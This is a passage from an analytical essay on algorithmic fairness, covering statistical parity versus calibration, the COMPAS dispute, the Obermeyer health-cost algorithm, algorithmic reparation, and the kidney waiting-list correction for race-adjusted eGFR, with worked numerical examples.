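Now suppose that biased assessors marked down exactly those 15 B applicants, who are in fact as well qualified as anyone. Group B then has 45 qualified applicants, and 105 qualified people are competing for 90 places.

If the university admits 60 A applicants and 30 B applicants, it rejects 15 of the 45 qualified B applicants (33%) and no qualified A applicants. If it admits 45 from each group, it rejects 15 of the 60 qualified A applicants (25%) and no qualified B applicants. Either way, every place goes to a qualified person and 15 qualified people are rejected, so the objection that equal admissions sacrifice merit does not apply here. The university only has to decide which group bears the shortage, and neither policy divides it evenly.

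To give every qualified applicant the same chance, 90 in 105, the university would admit about 51 people from A and 39 from B. Someone who believes in equal treatment can therefore support raising B's places from 30 to 39, because that only corrects the records. Raising them from 39 to 45 requires a redistributive argument. If the assessors had marked down 30 qualified B applicants instead of 15, both groups would have had 60 qualified members, and equal treatment alone would have led to 45 places each.

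All this assumes that the university can find the right people, since statistical parity fixes how many B applicants get in but doesn't help in choosing them. If the university knew only that the assessors had wronged 15 of the 70 B applicants recorded as unqualified, and chose 15 of the 70 by lot, it would find about three of them (15 × 15/70 ≈ 3.2). If the assessors had taken the same number of points off everyone in B, the university could go further down the ranking of B applicants.

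### Preserving and transforming bias

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, sort measures by a simple criterion. A measure is bias preserving if a perfect classifier, one that reproduces every recorded outcome, always satisfies it. Any other measure is bias transforming. (They developed the distinction for an argument about European law.)

By this criterion, error-rate parity and calibration are bias preserving, since admitting 60 and 30 satisfies both, and statistical parity is bias transforming. The 15 wrong records do not affect this classification, which matters because an auditor who compares the university's decisions with its own records finds no errors in either group, even though the university rejects a third of the qualified B applicants.

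A 2018 review listed 20 measures, and Wachter and colleagues count 13 of them as bias preserving, 11 without qualification. The other two are the simplest tests of equal treatment. One leaves the protected attribute out, and the other changes it while holding everything else fixed. A perfect classifier satisfies these two if it doesn't need the attribute to predict perfectly.

Their main example of preserved bias is the grading of English school leavers in 2020, when the pandemic stopped exams. The exam regulator, Ofqual, fitted pupils' grades to their schools' past results, so an excellent pupil at a school with a weak record could get a lower grade than she deserved. This happened disproportionately to poorer pupils and those from ethnic minorities. After a public outcry, the authorities used teachers' predictions instead. Wachter and colleagues point out that this fixed the algorithm but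 not the unequal schooling behind the records. In the example of the 200 applicants, this is like correcting the wrong records while leaving the accurate ones unchanged.

Conditional statistical parity and error-rate parity both require equal rates across groups for people who are alike in some respect, and somebody has to choose that respect. A bank applying conditional statistical parity might approve equal shares of Black and white applicants among those above a certain salary, and equal shares among those below it. Error-rate parity has the same form, with the recorded outcome in place of salary. People often use the recorded outcome without noticing that they have made a choice, because it is already in the data.

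A measure can be bias transforming without being redistributive. Dwork's condition on similar people falls in this class, because a perfect classifier can violate it by admitting one of two nearly identical applicants and rejecting the other. Yet a bank can satisfy the condition while taking every existing inequality as given in its measure of similarity. A rule that reserved all 90 places for group A would also be bias transforming. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that they have defined the class negatively and that its members need separate scrutiny. Their criterion is better at identifying measures that take the records as given than measures that serve a redistributive aim.

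Statistical parity is also easier to check than error rates. Checking it takes only the decisions and the applicants' groups, whereas a bank can't fully check its error rates without lending to some of the people it would refuse.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica used records from Broward County, Florida, to check COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting rearrest, for error-rate parity. Green recounts their finding that, among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have a "high risk" label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the label meant the same thing for both races, because Black and white defendants who had it were rearrested at similar rates. That measure is closely related to calibration.

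Both sides' figures were correct. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) reanalysed the records of 6,150 defendants and found a false positive rate of about 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white ones. Age, sex, criminal history and the seriousness of the charge explained part of the gap, but with those held constant, the odds of a false high-risk label were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants. She also confirmed that the scores were roughly calibrated and showed why the two findings occur together.

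Take a group of *n* defendants with base rate *p*, so that *pn* of them will be rearrested. The number correctly labelled high risk is pn(1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate. The number wrongly labelled is (1 − p)n × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of all high-risk labels that turn out to be correct. There are then (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong labels for every correct one, and so

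FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Northpointe's defence was that PPV was the same for both races. If FNR is also the same, *p* is the only quantity on the right of the formula that can differ, so FPR must differ whenever *p* does. In the Broward data, *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. With a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% for both groups, the formula gives false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white ones. Courts could equalise the actual false positive rates without changing PPV, but Chouldechova calculates that the score would then have to miss around 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested.

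The formula has a gap when every positive prediction is correct, because PPV is then 100%, both false positive rates are zero, and the base rates no longer matter. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, closed this gap with a theorem about scores in general. They define calibration more strictly, so that in each group, for example, 70% of the people who score 70% must have the outcome. Instead of equal error rates, they require that people who have the outcome score the same on average in both groups, and that people who don't have it also score the same on average in both groups.

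The core of the proof takes a few lines. Let *y* be the average score of people with the outcome and *x* the average score of people without it. In a calibrated group the average of all scores equals the base rate, so

p = py + (1 − p)x, and therefore p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x.

If the predictor makes any mistakes, *x* is above 0 and *y* is below 1, and dividing gives p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same too. The conditions can therefore hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictor is perfect, and can hold approximately only if one of these is approximately true. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software.

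An imperfect predictor might give each of the 200 applicants a score of either 70% or 20%. In group A, 80 applicants score 70%, of whom 56 are qualified, and 20 score 20%, of whom 4 are. In group B, 20 score 70%, of whom 14 are qualified, and 80 score 20%, of whom 16 are. Applicants with the same score are equally likely to be qualified in both groups. But if the university treats only the high scorers as qualified, it overlooks 16 of the 30 qualified B applicants (53%) and 4 of the 60 qualified A applicants (7%). Its false positive rates are 60% for A and 9% for B. This pattern hurts the group with the lower base rate at a university, where its qualified applicants are overlooked, but the group with the higher base rate in a court, where a false positive can mean jail.

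To equalise its false negative rates, the university would have to go further down the list in B than in A, which would shift places to B. Error-rate parity can therefore have a redistributive effect, but it redistributes only the burden of the predictor's mistakes. The shift shrinks as the predictor improves, and with perfect prediction the university is back at 60 and 30.

Chouldechova cautions that her data recorded arrests, whereas courts care about crimes. In 2015, American police forces cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch Black offenders more often than white offenders, the reoffending rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants partly reflect that difference, and ProPublica and Northpointe were both checking the score against inaccurate records.

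### A conflict between two kinds of fair contest?

Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, interpret the theorem through two conceptions of equality of opportunity. They argue that calibration expresses formal equality of opportunity, under which people with the same qualifications get the same result. Error-rate parity, in their reading, expresses what the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin calls "formal-plus" equality of opportunity, which adds bonus points for groups whose future performance a test underestimates. They think the two measures conflict because people enter the contest with unequal life chances, which show up as different base rates, and neither measure addresses that inequality. They use the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a society that opens its warrior class to everyone and picks the best fighters, but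 where the warriors' children keep winning because only they have had the training.

Unequal life chances are a plausible diagnosis for COMPAS, but pairing error-rate parity with Fishkin's idea seems wrong. A test underestimates a group when its members go on to do better than others with the same score. This is a calibration failure, which bonus points correct. The scores of 70% and 20% underestimate neither group, yet the error rates still differ greatly. The theorem also holds whatever causes the base rates to differ. It applies to men's and women's rearrest rates, for example, and few people would attribute women's lower rate to better life chances.

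Green argues that the conflict appears inescapable because people look only at the moment of decision. Reforms like those he proposes for college admissions would bring the base rates closer together and make errors less harmful.

### When are equal rates justified?

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) describe two assumptions an institution can make about qualities it can't observe, such as an applicant's perseverance. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the data closely reflect these qualities. The second, "we're all equal", is that the qualities are distributed nearly the same way in every group, whatever the data show.

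They prove that each assumption supports a different kind of rule. If the data reflect people's qualities, a rule that treats people with similar data similarly also treats people with similar qualities similarly. If the groups are equal, a rule that gives them equal results does not discriminate, in the sense that it doesn't separate the groups more than it separates people within each group. This second guarantee fails if one group is better qualified on the whole, because equal rates then give some of its members worse decisions than less qualified members of the other group receive.

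If 15 records are wrong, neither assumption is true. The records understate how many applicants in group B are qualified, but group A still has more qualified applicants. The fair numbers are near 51 for A and 39 for B under either side's reasoning about qualified people. Real cases probably look like this more often than they fit either assumption, which is a reason to estimate how wrong the records are before choosing a measure.

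Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal". A university might accept that the groups differ in achievement but ignore the difference because applicants can't help which school they went to. They say the two readings are mathematically equivalent. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, think the readings need separate defences, and they add an earlier stage, people's potential at birth. They distinguish "life's bias", which makes people with equal potential develop unequal abilities, from "measurement bias", which makes equal abilities look unequal when measured.

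They take an example from Reuben Binns, who writes on algorithmic fairness. Suppose a bank's records show that women repay loans less reliably than men. Lenders may have let men pay late without penalty, which would be measurement bias. Or women may more often be raising children alone and have less money to repay with, in which case the records are accurate and the difference is life's bias. A borrower controls neither, so someone who would correct for measurement bias because it isn't her fault has the same reason to correct for life's bias.

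Life's bias is not always unjust. Hertweck and colleagues give the example of parents reading bedtime stories, which may raise their children's test scores. Some philosophers see no injustice in that, even if the habit is more common in some cultures than in others. They suggest that the most natural moral rule is that statistical parity is right if and only if the groups have equal potential at birth and now differ because of measurement bias or unjust life's bias. Applying this rule requires a theory of justice as well as data.

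A luck egalitarian rule for admissions would work similarly. The economist John Roemer proposed comparing people only with others in the same circumstances, since a mark that takes little effort in one school may take a great deal in another. As Arif Khan and colleagues explain, two people at the same percentile of their own groups then count as equally deserving. For the 200 applicants, this means admitting the top 45% of each group, or 45 people from each. This argument for statistical parity holds even when every record is correct. The rule's weakness is how it defines groups. If the university sorts applicants by race alone, a rich B applicant competes against poor B applicants and will often beat them. Arif Khan and colleagues also describe a more demanding approach, based on John Rawls's principle that equally talented people should have equal prospects. It would add tutoring and scholarships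 for admitted students whose circumstances will continue to hold them back.

### A congenital disorder and a flood

Hertweck and colleagues then reject their own rule, using two invented cases. In one, a severe congenital disorder is more common among "green" children than "orange" children only because discrimination has kept green mothers poor and living near factories whose pollution causes the disorder. A treatment during pregnancy cures it but leaves the child with monthly migraines. Doctors have a perfect test for the disorder, so they treat a higher share of green pregnancies than orange ones. Because the inequality behind this difference is unjust, the rule requires equal treatment rates. But equal rates would mean leaving some sick children untreated or giving migraines to healthy ones, and nobody would be better off.

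The medical case shows that the rule doesn't hold universally, but it is less informative about university places, which nearly every applicant wants, qualified or not. Hertweck and colleagues reply that places aren't good for everyone either, because a student can end up on a course that is too hard for her. That is true of some students. But unlike in the medical case, someone must lose, because the 15 A applicants whom equal admissions exclude want the same places as the 15 B applicants admitted instead.

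In the other case, rescue drones fly to a flooded city and its suburbs. Most orange people live in the crowded city and most green people in the suburbs, only because each group slightly prefers to live near its own members. Sending the drones where they will save the most lives gives an orange person ten times a green person's chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for more equal chances, though they accept balancing this against the number of lives saved. Since injustice didn't determine where people live, statistical parity can be right even without injustice.

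The intuition is strong, but it seems to concern where people live rather than which group they belong to. An orange family in the suburbs has the same complaint as its green neighbours. The planners could also equalise the two groups' rates by giving priority to the few green residents of the city, which would not help anyone on a suburban roof. Equal need therefore explains the intuition better than statistical parity does.

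### Predict first, then choose a principle

If need, desert and potential can each justify a different distribution, it may be a mistake to build the choice among them into a statistical measure. In *From Fair Predictions to Just Decisions?*, Kuppler and colleagues (2022) propose separating prediction from decision. The prediction step aims only for accuracy for everyone. In the decision step, the institution openly chooses a principle of justice and uses the predictions to allocate the good according to it.

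They discuss four principles. Equality calls for a lottery, or for whatever allocation leaves people's final positions most equal. Desert favours people with the strongest record of contribution or effort, need those furthest from an acceptable life, and efficiency those who would gain the most. In one of their examples, a university department predicts how often other researchers will cite each person's work. It could invite the 10% with the highest predictions to interview for permanent jobs, on grounds of desert, and offer a career support programme to the 10% of its staff with the lowest, on grounds of need.

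The same perfect predictions for the 200 applicants can lead to different allocations of the 90 places, depending on how the institution decides who gets one. If the places are a reward for being qualified, 60 go to A and 30 to B. If they are places on a preparatory course for people who are not yet qualified, 40 A applicants and 70 B applicants need one, and choosing among them at random gives A about 33 places and B about 57. A lottery among all 200 would give each group 45 places on average, with only about 40 of the 90 winners qualified. An institution can therefore pursue a strongly redistributive aim with an accurate predictor, as long as it hands out something that people with low scores need.

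Kuppler and colleagues would require "error fairness" at the prediction step, meaning that the size and direction of errors must not depend on any feature of a person, legally protected or not. In their example, one public agency controls access to a benefit, and a system that makes worse mistakes about left-handed people wrongs them too. They describe error fairness as an ideal that may be impossible to reach, and it is nearly always impossible when the outcome is yes or no. A score of 70% is either 30 points too low or 70 too high, while a score of 20% is either 80 too low or 20 too high. Errors therefore depend on the score, and through it on the person's features, unless the predictor is perfect or everyone has the same risk. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem has similar exceptions. A weaker requirement, that errors average out to zero for every kind of person, can be met in principle,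 but it is a version of calibration and leaves error rates unequal.

The conflict between measures therefore remains under the proposal, but officials who must write down "need" or "desert" as their principle will find it harder to present that choice as a technical setting. Kuppler and colleagues also warn that a prediction can be accurate about the wrong thing if an institution has chosen a poor indicator of the quality it cares about.

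### Predicting illness instead of cost

The best-known case of a poor indicator comes from American health care. Health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs, and because places are limited, many used commercial software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used product that predicted each patient's future medical costs. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, and the software gave them lower scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

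The usual measures would not have revealed this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) notes that the software predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, so an auditor who checked its predictions against recorded costs would have found no problem. Statistical parity, which requires equal rates of selection, would have made matters worse by cutting Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to about 12%, their share of the patients in the study.

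Changing the target worked better. When the researchers trained their own models, Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group with total cost as the target and 27% with the number of active chronic conditions as the target. The manufacturer confirmed the original finding on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, and worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health. This reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, or by 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. The main study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) stresses, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The new target also has a weakness, because a chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor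 has diagnosed it, and patients with poor access to care will have fewer diagnoses.

A believer in equal treatment can welcome the change because it gives equally sick patients equal help without giving race any weight. Whether it also counts as redistribution depends on what the programme was for. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) takes the aim to be finding the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and on that view cost was a bad stand-in for illness. But an insurer that ran such a programme to reduce its future bills would have had good reason to predict cost. For that insurer, predicting illness instead would mean replacing efficiency with need as the goal, and moving resources to sicker patients it had not set out to help.

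## What does a remedy for past exclusion look like inside a decision system?

When the manufacturer of the health-care software changed the software's target, sicker Black patients could expect more help in future, but the change did not compensate patients whom the old scores had already passed over. A reparative remedy is a change to a decision rule designed to make up for an identified past exclusion, so its designer has to consider that exclusion as well as future decisions.

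The designer first has to decide which exclusion the remedy addresses. A university making up for one biased admissions program needs a different rule from one making up for a century of segregated schooling. Someone then has to decide who qualifies, whether the people the old rule harmed, their descendants, or everyone in the group. They also have to decide how large the correction should be, and Costanza-Chock's admissions example showed how widely the possible answers differ. The remaining choices are who will be disadvantaged by the remedy and when it will end. These choices affect one another. For example, a remedy for named individuals ends when they have all received it, while a remedy for a whole group can continue until someone decides that it has done enough.

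### Algorithmic reparation

Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) make the best-known general proposal in *Algorithmic Reparation*, which Davis and Williams later developed into a book. They object to what they call algorithmic idealism, the habit of designing software as though society would be a fair contest if not for prejudice and imperfect statistics. They want designers to direct resources to people whom institutions have systematically deprived of them.

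The proposal rests on intersectional theory, so a designer can't correct for sex and race as if they were separate. Categories that look natural also conceal hierarchies, so deleting the category from a program leaves the hierarchy in place. Davis and colleagues then extend the legal idea of reparation, which normally requires a culprit, a victim and a link between them. Oppression that works through institutions, language and habit rarely has a culprit, so they drop the requirement. They know that Young, among others, doubted whether reparation suits structural harm. Aurora Zhang (2023), in *Redress and worldmaking*, points out that philosophers dispute what "reparations" means.

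*Algorithmic Reparation* discusses a program that Amazon developed in 2014 to rank job applicants. Amazon left out applicants' sex but trained the program on ten years of records from a mostly male workforce, and the program marked down graduates of women's colleges. Amazon couldn't fix this and abandoned the program. Davis and colleagues would have made gender a primary variable. The program could add weight to applications from women, trans and non-binary people, perhaps lower scores associated with stereotypical signs of white masculinity, and correct for age, race and disability within each gender. For risk scores used in courts, they suggest that the threshold for high risk might be higher for Black defendants than for others. They also want archivists to help choose the training data and the people whom a system affects to help build it. If a hiring program still can't help remedy past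 exclusion, they would rather the company not use one.

Davis and colleagues don't say how large the weights should be. Suppose a woman's application gains three points and a Black applicant's gains four. A Black woman's application would gain seven if the two disadvantages simply added up, but intersectional theory gives reason to doubt that they do. The designer may therefore need a separate figure for each combination of attributes. With the six two-valued attributes in Costanza-Chock's audit, that would mean 63 corrections relative to the most favoured group. Davis and colleagues also don't say who would lose the jobs or when the weights should return to zero. They mention a project to build tools that favour whichever decisions reduce inequality most. Taken literally, that would have required Amazon to hire only women until its workforce was balanced, and nothing suggests that they want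 this.

They could reasonably reply that the figures depend on local circumstances and that the people affected should choose them. But two designers could then follow the proposal faithfully and hire quite different people.

### Eight applicants for four places

An invented example helps compare the instruments a designer could use. A university has four places. Four applicants from group A scored 90, 84, 80 and 76. Four applicants from group B, which the university used to exclude, scored 82, 78, 74 and 70.

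| Rule | Who gets in | Who loses a place |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | A90, A84, B82, A80 | – |
| A threshold five points lower for B | A90, A84, B82, B78 | A80 |
| Two places reserved for B | A90, A84, B82, B78 | A80 |
| Points for a poor background, with extra places | A90, A84, B82, A80, A76 | Nobody |
| Five points restored to B78 alone | A90, A84, B82, B78 | A80 |

Lowering B's threshold by five points is the same as adding five points to every B score, so B78 overtakes A80. Reserving two places for B has the same result this year. So does the last rule, assuming the university has proof that an examiner wrongly took five points off B78.

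The remedies give different results the next year. Suppose A's scores are unchanged and B's are 72, 60, 58 and 50. The lower threshold admits only B72, narrowly ahead of A76. Reserving two places also admits B60 instead of A80, so the correction has in effect grown to more than 20 points. Restoring credit admits nobody from B, unless one of the new applicants has also lost points by mistake. A group threshold therefore fixes the size of the correction and lets the number of places vary, while reserved places fix the number and let the size of the correction vary. A university that knows how far its scores understate a group's ability has a reason to choose the threshold. Reserved places make more sense if it knows how many places it withheld.

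The rule with extra places comes from Jung-Ah Lee's *A Mechanism-Based Planning Framework for Equitable and Merit-Preserving University Admissions* (2025). Let S be the applicant's position in the national ranking of family circumstances, from 0 for the poorest to 1 for the richest. An applicant below the middle gains α(0.5 − S) points, where α sets the strength of the correction. The university first fills its regular places on raw scores. It then adds a place for each rejected applicant whose corrected score reaches the lowest score that won a regular place. If A76 comes from the 10th percentile and α is 15, he gains 15 × 0.4 = 6 points, passes the mark of 80 and gets an extra, fifth place. The table assumes that the other rejected applicants come from the better-off half.

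Lee simulated the rule on the mathematics scores of 6,377 Korean 15-year-olds, with regular places for the top 10%. Values of α from 5 to 15 added only four to nine places to the roughly 640 regular ones, and nobody lost a place. A larger α would help more people, but the university would have to fund more places. The rule also considers present circumstances rather than past exclusion, so a rich applicant from group B gets nothing from it, even if the university excluded her grandparents.

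### The kidney waiting list

American transplant hospitals have restored credit for waiting time nationwide. According to the National Academies, the system for allocating kidneys ranks candidates mainly by how long they have waited. An adult's waiting time normally starts when a hospital registers her with kidney function of 20 millilitres per minute or less, or when she begins dialysis, whichever comes first.

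Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* that an equation published in 1999 raised the estimate by 21% for Black patients, on the theory that they had more muscle. A later equation raised it by 16%. With the 21% factor, a Black patient's unadjusted estimate had to fall to about 16.5 (20 ÷ 1.21) before the adjusted one reached 20, while other patients could qualify with an unadjusted estimate of 20.

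The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which maintains the list, barred race-adjusted estimates from 27 July 2022. This changed only future calculations, so the network added a second rule, effective 5 January 2023. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2022) sets two conditions for a correction. The list must record the candidate as Black or African American, and a document must show an estimate that was above 20 with the race factor and would have been 20 or less without it. The hospital, not the patient, has to apply. Hospitals had until 3 January 2024 to review their lists, tell every candidate the result and submit the corrections.

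The court's opinion in *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (2025) shows how the calculation worked for Dexter Welch. His waiting time originally ran from 24 April 2018, the day he started dialysis. In late 2023 his hospital, Vanderbilt University Medical Center, found a test from 11 September 2011 that gave an estimate of 23 with the race factor and 19 without it. Backdating his waiting time to that test added 2,417 days. Each day is worth 1/365 of a point, so Welch gained 6.62 points.

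The arithmetic is exact, but it assumes that Welch's doctors would have had him registered straight away in 2011. Under the ordinary rules, a low estimate starts a patient's waiting time only if a hospital has registered him. A white patient with an estimate of 19 in 2011 whose doctor didn't refer him until he was on dialysis would also have had his waiting time counted from 2018. Giving Welch the benefit of the doubt seems fair, since he wasn't responsible for the uncertainty, though it goes slightly beyond giving equal blood tests equal results. The calculation also assumes that the unadjusted estimate is right. Obayemi and colleagues report that some experts regarded dropping race as an unscientific concession to campaigners, before a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended it in 2021.

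### Twenty-one thousand corrections

According to HealthDay (2026), 21,119 candidates had received credit by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of them had received a kidney. Some of those people would have had a transplant anyway, so not all of these transplants resulted from the credit.

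The figures come from a March 2026 study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues in JAMA Internal Medicine, which compared transplant rates among 181,314 candidates before and after the rule. The rate for Black candidates jumped by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings. The rate for everyone else changed by 0.6, which was not statistically significant. Another event in January 2023 could explain the increase only if it helped Black candidates and hardly anyone else.

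Both rates then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund said the gains had flattened because the policy had repaid a historical debt. That would explain the fall among Black candidates, but not the equally fast fall among other candidates. In addition, nearly two-thirds of the people with credit had not yet received a kidney.

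The remedy missed many candidates. Jesse Schold found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received credit in the first year, with wide variation between hospitals (Glasgow, 2026, *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients*). Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black patients whom the network had flagged at Northwestern, the largest transplant centre in Illinois. The hospital obtained between one month and 21 years of credit for 109 of them and found no qualifying laboratory result for 104. Of the rest, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 were no longer on the list and nine had died.

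A result may be missing because it is in another clinic's files, or because the patient saw no doctor until her kidneys failed. In the second case, the race factor never delayed her, although poor access to care probably did. Schold suspects that patients with better access to care had better records. At Northwestern, patients with and without credit did not differ significantly in insurance, education or neighbourhood deprivation. This counts against his suspicion, but a study of 274 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

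A rule change in June 2025 required hospitals to keep a written protocol for finding eligible patients. According to OPTN (2025), the protocol must specify how they confirm a candidate's race and which sources they will search for old results. The remedy therefore continues beyond the 2024 deadline. It needs no closing date because it will end when the last patients with race-adjusted results leave the list.

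### The patients who sued

Welch's 6.62 points came too late to help him because his hospital had made him inactive on the list in October 2022 due to his poor health, so he could not receive a kidney. He sued Vanderbilt and the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit that manages the transplant network. The court refused an injunction because he already had his waiting time back and an order to stop using the race factor would not improve his condition. It dismissed his federal discrimination claim against UNOS but let the one against Vanderbilt continue.

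By October 2024 patients had filed at least ten such lawsuits (Robinson, 2024, *Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility*). In February 2026 a federal judge in Georgia let a Black veteran's case go ahead (Law360, *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing*). That month a judge in Los Angeles was considering whether another case could proceed on behalf of thousands of patients (Daily Journal, 2026, *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit*). UNOS has argued in a proposed class action that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores (Law360, *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*).

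These patients are suing over the original race factor. Opponents of race-conscious medicine have mostly pursued targets other than the waiting-time credit. America First Legal, a conservative group, sued in 2025 for government records on race and transplants (Washington Examiner, *HHS faces transparency lawsuit over race-focused organ transplant reforms under Biden*, 2025). The Federalist (2026) quotes a new federal rule that hospitals should not allocate organs "on the basis of race", but that rule concerns a payment scheme for hospitals. The credit may be hard to challenge because it barely depends on group membership. If the network deleted "Black" from the rule and restored time to anyone whose estimate a race factor had pushed above 20, it would reach almost exactly the same people.

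### Why a university can't do the same sum

The network could calculate Welch's loss because a known factor had distorted a number that was still on record, and because the network's own rules convert days into points. Welch was also still registered with it. Few institutions with a history of exclusion meet all of these conditions.

St George's had some of the information needed for a remedy. Its program deducted known amounts for sex and foreign names, so the school could have rerun any forms it had kept without the deductions and listed the applicants who should have been interviewed. If there were 60 a year, and they would have done as well as other interviewees, about 42 of them (70%) would have received offers. Nobody can say which 42, because the interviews never took place, but the school could have compensated all 60 for a lost chance without identifying who would have received a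 place. For the years before the program, when selectors followed private habits, even a list of those wrongly denied interviews would be guesswork.

A university that shut a group out for a century is in a much worse position. Most of the people it would have admitted never applied, and today's applicants are different people. The figure of 20,000 withheld places in the earlier invented example depends on the assumption that the university would otherwise have admitted the group in proportion to its population every year. In reality, schools often excluded the same group too, so fewer of its members would have been ready to apply. There is also no standard for how many places now would make up for one withheld in 1930.

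What a lender owes for past exclusion is even harder to measure, because the losses grow over time. A family that couldn't get a mortgage in 1960 also missed the rise in the house's price, and perhaps the business the children could have started by borrowing against the house. Other families never applied because they expected to be refused. A bank can set up a special purpose credit programme, with easier terms for a group that has lacked credit, but it can't work out those terms from its old records. Several institutions usually caused the harm together, and the records seldom show each one's share.

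Davis and colleagues are right that a legal model of reparation would leave most structural harm without a remedy, but their alternative gives a bank no way to decide whether the right correction is 10 points or 50. Even so, an institution that can't measure its whole debt still owes something. It can restore what it can document and present anything further as a policy choice, with reasons that people can dispute.

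### Helping the unharmed and missing the harmed

Lee objects that group membership is an imprecise indicator of disadvantage, so remedies based on it include some people who don't need help and leave out others who do. The transplant network could have given every Black candidate the median credit of 1.7 years. That would have helped patients whose records had disappeared, but it would also have given credit to candidates whom the race factor had never delayed, and Welch would have received almost five years less than he was due. The network required proof of delay instead, so most of its mistakes are failures to credit patients who were delayed.

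Which mistake is worse depends partly on why the evidence is missing. If clinics failed to keep or share test results, a patient who loses her credit because a document is missing is harmed twice by the health system's failings. The network could give a standard credit to patients who were diagnosed with kidney disease before dialysis but whose test results are missing. Requiring individual proof can also limit a remedy to very few people, as at St George's, which made only three offers.

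Davis and colleagues could instead answer the objection by arguing that excluding a group affects even members who never applied. Women who saw how few women worked in technology may have trained for something else. This is a good reason for Amazon to recruit more widely, but a weaker one for choosing a particular woman over a particular man. A woman whom the program marked down in 2015 gains nothing when the company hires a different woman years later.

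### Who gave up the kidneys?

The kidney correction also moved some people down the list who had done nothing wrong. Ebony Boulware, a doctor who was not involved in the study, wrote that its findings suggest no harm to patients of other races. That may be too reassuring. Black candidates made up 31.1% of those studied, so if every additional transplant for them had come at the expense of the others, the others' rate would have fallen by about 5.3 × 31.1/68.9 = 2.4 per 1,000 listings. It rose by an estimated 0.6 instead, but the overall transplant rate was growing, which may have hidden part of the loss. Someone whom Welch would have overtaken, had he been well enough, would still have waited longer for a kidney.

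But such a person loses a lead that a faulty formula had created. She isn't to blame for that lead, but she had no claim to keep it. This reply works well for the kidney list and badly for A80, who loses her place because of a reserve or a lower threshold. She may have gained nothing from exclusions that ended before she was born. The university would treat her more fairly if it remedied its own past exclusions by funding additional places, as in Lee's scheme. A hospital can't create additional kidneys, but it can pay damages, and a patient who is too ill for a transplant has more use for money than for points.

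### "Black" or "Not Black"

Another objection is that a remedy based on group categories helps to preserve them. UNOS criticised the old calculators for offering only "Black" and "Not Black", with no option for people of mixed ancestry, and called race an unreliable proxy for genetic difference. Yet the correction requires hospitals to sort patients by the same category. According to HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, a candidate listed under several races may have had an affected estimate if one of them is Black. Anyone not recorded as Black is ineligible, because laboratories supposedly never applied the factor to them. This assumes that the laboratory and the list classified everyone in the same way.

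Still, the kidney rule uses the category to describe what a formula did to someone in the past. It doesn't require hospitals to treat future patients differently, and it will lapse once the old test results are no longer in use. A standing bonus for women applying to Amazon would instead require the company to classify each new applicant for as long as the bonus lasted. Fraser expected repeated affirmative remedies of this kind to breed resentment of the people they help.

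Davis and colleagues can rightly cite Amazon's program as evidence that a company doesn't get rid of a category by refusing to record it. But the program supports recording applicants' sex and checking the results, as the Commission for Racial Equality recommended for race, more clearly than it supports adding points. A company that does add points could at least state in advance what evidence would lead it to stop, and set a date by which someone has to justify them again.

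## Do group-level fairness rules help the people they are meant to help?

A company that promises to justify its extra points again by a set date will need evidence that the points helped someone. Statistical parity and error-rate parity need the same kind of evidence, because both measure only how a system treats groups when it makes decisions, not what happens to people afterwards. A loan can ruin someone who can't repay it, and a medical test can cost a healthy patient a day's wages. Most of the evidence comes from models and simulations, though researchers have recently tested one parity rule on real advertisements.

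### When a loan lowers a credit score

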